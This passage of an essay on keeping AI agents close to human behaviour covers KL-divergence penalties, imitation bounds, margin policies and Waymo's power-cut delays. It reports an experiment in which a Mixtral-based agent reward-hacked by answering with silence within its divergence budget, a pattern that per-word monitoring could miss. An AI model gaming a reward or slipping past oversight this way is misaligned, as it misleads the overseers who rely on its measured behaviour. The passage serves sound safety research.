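$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \;\text{ bits}$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument or, for $E$, recognises it. $U$ is the agent's goal, $v$ is the score the policy has to beat, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The bound applies no matter how safely the demonstrator behaves.

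More recordings help very little. They make simple new events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model rated how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher ratings. The agent had a fixed limit on its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation.

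With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent also stopped leaving blank lines between turns to fit in more empty replies. It used much of its budget on the first few turns, after which staying silent used little more of it. With a budget of 10 nats, it used nearly all of it on moving towards silence and partly succeeded.

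A language model that compared the transcripts rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and above the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time. In longer conversations, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, although both were allowed less divergence per word. Engineers who monitor only the average divergence per word could miss this.

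A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to a chance of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent's behavior probably diverged more from people's than from the imitator's.

The experiment does not test the whole theory. The proof assumes that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, but the experiment shows only that silence was simple and earned a good reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal imitator, and the researchers trained only seven agents, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little.

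### Can the penalty be repaired?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* that staying close to a trusted policy can prevent a machine from exploiting a faulty reward, if the reward tracks the true aim in situations that the trusted policy encounters. In four settings, including simulated traffic, limiting how far the machine strayed into unusual situations worked better than penalising unusual actions, since a series of ordinary actions can still lead to a very unusual situation.

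Whether a more capable agent should keep the human margin depends largely on how wrong its reward can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the reward's errors have heavy tails, a policy can get an enormous reward with little KL divergence from the base model, yet be no more useful. The reward models measured in the paper seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring, but other rewards may not.

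Some engineers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, leaves it out because such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. Neither method is designed to preserve a demonstrator's caution.

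Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. Suppose the person is driving, and one model gives her a 0.9 probability of braking and 0.1 of overtaking, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, overtakes with probability 0.1 and asks for help the remaining 0.3 of the time. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives any of the person's actions a higher probability than she does, so a penalty for diverging from the imitator is at least as strict as a penalty for diverging from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator in practice.

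A newer proposal relies less on imitation. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that plans for reward but believes that a huge loss is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from anything new. When its expected reward falls too low, a human or other trusted mentor takes over. The mentor only has to know something safe to do, not recognise every danger. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that it never causes certain simple kinds of event through its own planning before a mentor has caused them. These results also concern an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly.

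### What the human margin costs

Keeping a human margin can waste a lot of time and road space. If every car were self-driving, five metres long and travelling at 30 metres per second, a lane could carry about 3,600 cars an hour with the shortest safe gap, but only about 1,600 with the human gap. Other drivers are also more likely to cut in when the gap is long.

The human margin can also be too narrow. A clerk can reasonably delete a file without backing it up, but a program that deletes a million files needs a stricter rule.

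### Four policies at the edge

The person at the edge stops 3.46 metres back. A machine with an ordinary error of 0.1 metres could copy her margin, calculate its own, calculate its own but never go below hers, or ask before departing from hers. The table shows the average loss per attempt under each policy. With greater reach, a fall causes a loss of a million units instead of 1,000. A lapse makes the machine as unsteady as the person on one attempt in a hundred.

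| Policy | No lapses | Unknown lapses | Greater reach, known lapses | Greater reach, unknown lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| Recalculate | 0.43 | 3.85 | 4.31 | 2,908 |
| Recalculate, but never go below the human margin | 3.46 | 3.46 | 4.31 | 6.15 |
| Ask first | 0.43 | 2.14 | 4.31 | 4.31 |

The last row leaves out the cost of asking, and assumes that whoever answers knows about the lapses.

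With ordinary stakes, a machine should recalculate the margin freely unless it is about 89 per cent likely to have lapses it hasn't allowed for. When the machine has greater reach, a one in 1,000 chance of such lapses is enough to make the human margin worth keeping as a minimum. Engineers should include that chance in the calculation if they can estimate it, and use the minimum only when they can't.

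Copying the human margin requires the least knowledge. Engineers need only recordings from similar situations and a reason to think that the machine is no clumsier than the demonstrator, sees no less and has no greater reach. To recalculate the margin, they also need to know what the demonstrator values, how other people will respond, and how often the machine makes both small and large errors. The large errors are the hardest to measure because they are rare.

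To use the human margin as a minimum, engineers need all of this and must also know which direction is safer. More distance from an edge is always safer, but a car that slows down on a motorway may cause a crash behind it.

A machine that asks first has to recognise when it is about to depart from human practice, and it needs time to ask and somebody who knows the answer. A car can't consult anyone once the brake lights ahead come on, so engineers would have to test and approve a shorter gap beforehand, perhaps only for dry motorways. If the machine at the edge asked before every attempt and lost more than about 3 units each time by asking, it would do better to copy humans in the case without lapses, but one question that settled 1,000 attempts would be well worth asking.

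Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can ask its mentor for help less and less often while its average performance approaches the mentor's, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The agent asks when a situation differs too much from those it has seen. It therefore needs a good measure of similarity, and what it learns in one situation must apply in similar ones.

### When every car asks at once

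Machines that ask for human help can cause delays when many of them ask at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that cars stopped mid-ride across the city, and that videos showed several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

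Suppose one operator can answer 120 questions an hour. She can keep up if 100 cars each ask one question in that hour, but if a power cut makes each car ask ten, 880 questions are still waiting at the end of it. The cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis did this during a real power cut, so operators might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

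Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars. After the power cut, it began sending information about regional outages to the whole fleet so the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively.
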